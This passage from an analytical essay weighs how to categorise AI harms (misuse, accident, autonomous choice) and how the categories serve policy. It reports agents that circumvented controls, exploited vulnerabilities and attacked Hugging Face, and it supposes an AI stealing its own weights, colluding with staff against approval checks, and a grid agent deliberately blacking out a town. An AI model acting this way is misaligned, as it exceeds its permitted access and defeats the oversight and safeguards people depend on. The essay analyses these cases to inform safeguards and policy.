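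Nielsen thinks the emphasis on rogue machines has done harm in two ways. Some people find the rogue story implausible and so dismiss existential risk altogether. Others accept it and go to work on alignment, which can make AI more attractive to buyers. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made ChatGPT politer and helped it succeed. That success brought money and talent into the race to build more powerful systems. He compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength. She needs it to reach the Olympics, but training nothing else can hold her back.

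Nielsen argues that the difference between misuse and loss of control isn't fundamental. Readers often took him to be saying that misuse was the real problem, which he emphatically denies.

One answer is that his argument is about a hazard, while the three categories describe the routes from a hazard to harm. Removing the hazard would close every route at once, and in small cases people can sometimes do this. If a grid agent can't switch off a whole town, neither an intruder nor the agent's own planning can use it to cause that blackout. But when people keep a dangerous capability because it is useful, they have to know which routes are open. A laboratory that stores a deadly virus needs locks against thieves and filters against leaks, even though the virus is the danger in both cases.

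This answer doesn't address Nielsen's worry about funding. A government that funds only research on obedient machines might leave people defenceless against someone who orders a machine to do something terrible. Nielsen would like more effort to go into institutions and defences outside the AI companies. That is an argument against treating the third category as the whole problem, and separating the categories helps to make it, because it shows which dangers would remain even if machines were well aligned.

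His objection is also weaker for today's systems than for the ones he has in mind. The agents that attacked Hugging Face hadn't found a recipe for ruin. Many people and programs can break into a company's servers, so the unusual thing about the attack was that nobody had ordered it.

### Whether talk of choice lets makers escape blame

Many people dislike the third category because it seems to give companies an excuse. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures many important issues. After the attack on Hugging Face, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, told Scientific American that the agent hadn't really been running amok.

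OpenAI's account of the incident illustrates the critics' concern. In the opening summary, OpenAI says the models circumvented controls, exploited vulnerabilities and gained access to the internet. It also says they were "operating under reduced safeguards", but doesn't say who reduced them. A reader could clearly understand what the models did while learning almost nothing about what the staff did.

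A separate category could seem to excuse the people responsible for a system. The legal risk is smaller than it looks, since California already bars defendants in civil cases from arguing in their defense that an AI acted autonomously. The effect on public opinion is harder to prevent, but naming the people along with the system can help. For example, a report could say, "The agent switched off the town, and the utility had given it control of every switch without a lock." The first clause alone would be true, but it would omit the utility's role and could be read as an excuse.

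Leaving out the system's choice can also mislead people. "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" suggests that someone at the company ordered a crime, and there is no evidence of that. A company may even prefer to leave the choice out. If it says only that a test was misconfigured, it can announce that it has fixed the test, and customers may not ask whether the model they are paying for would do the same thing in their own offices. They are much more likely to ask if they know what the agent was trying to achieve.

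The objection is therefore a good reason to drop the word "rogue", which suggests rebellion. It is a weaker reason to drop the category, as long as people use "choice" to explain how a harm happened and not to assign blame.

### Mixed cases

Some harms involve both a person's bad intent and a system's, as when a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights. Shah and colleagues expect that developers can mostly handle such cases with the safeguards against each, but say that some may need safeguards of their own.

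A developer might require a staff member to approve any transfer of the weights, assuming that person will catch a dishonest AI. It might also use an AI to watch the staff for theft. Each safeguard works only if the party doing the checking is honest, so both fail if the staff member and the AI are working together. The developer would need a third check that neither of them controls.

A single event can also involve both misuse and autonomous harm, if a system chooses to do more harm than its user wants. Suppose a thief orders the grid agent to cut the power to one jewellery shop so that the alarm fails. The agent blacks out the whole town because that is easier, even though the thief wants to avoid bringing police onto the streets. Cutting the shop's power is misuse. The rest of the blackout is autonomous harm if the agent knew how far it would spread, since neither the thief nor the developer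 wanted it.

Bensinger described a more extreme version, in which someone tries to become a dictator with the help of an AI he can't control. Bensinger would class this as an accident, because what the man wanted makes no difference if he can't get it. That is reasonable for predicting the outcome, but the man's ambition matters a great deal for prevention, since the disaster wouldn't have begun without it.

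Byrnes raised another awkward case in the discussion under Krueger's post. In this hypothetical, two countries fight a war with AI on both sides, each AI does what its designers intended, and the crossfire wipes out humanity. He wasn't sure either country would have to count as a bad actor. Nobody aimed at extinction, so it would be an unintended consequence of many deliberate attacks.

### Whether blurred categories can guide policy

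Shah and colleagues say their overlapping areas are "not a categorization". Whether this undermines a policy that relies on such areas depends on what the policy uses them for.

An unclear boundary between two categories causes problems when a payment depends on which one applies, but it does little harm when people can prepare for both. For example, ordinary home insurance in the United States usually covers damage from wind but not from flooding. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, many owners whose houses had been destroyed went to court over whether wind or water had done it. A builder on the same coast can tie down the roof against wind and raise the floor against water without having to decide which will destroy the house.

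The grid agent's owner can often do what the builder does. Suppose that after a blackout, investigators can't tell whether the agent lacked a record or cut off the town on purpose. Correcting the records costs $10,000 a year and prevents a repeat only if the cause was a missing record. Monitoring the agent for concealment costs $50,000 a year and prevents a repeat only if the agent chose the blackout. If the utility does nothing about the true cause, further blackouts will cost an average of $200,000 a year. Let *p* be the probability that the agent chose the blackout. Monitoring is worth paying for if

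*p* × $200,000 > $50,000

which is true when *p* is above 25%. Correcting the records is worth paying for if 1 − *p* is above 5%. At even odds the utility should do both, at a total cost of $60,000. Correcting only the records would cost $10,000 plus an expected $100,000 in further blackouts. The utility doesn't need to know which category the blackout belongs to. It needs only a rough idea of the odds, and without a third category it might never have considered the monitoring.

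Reporting rules can also work when the borders between categories are blurred. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* says that OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour about two months after the attack became public, and announced a system for disclosing such incidents. That description covers both mistakes and choices, so the company can report an incident before anyone has worked out the agent's reasons. A description that is too broad would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones, but a reporting office can sort them later.

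A category with unclear boundaries is much riskier when punishment or compensation depends on it. If a company paid less for harm that its agent had chosen, its lawyers would describe mistakes as choices. If it paid more, they would do the reverse. Either rule would give the company a reason to keep poor records of its agents' actions, because good records would be the best evidence of which category a harm belongs to.
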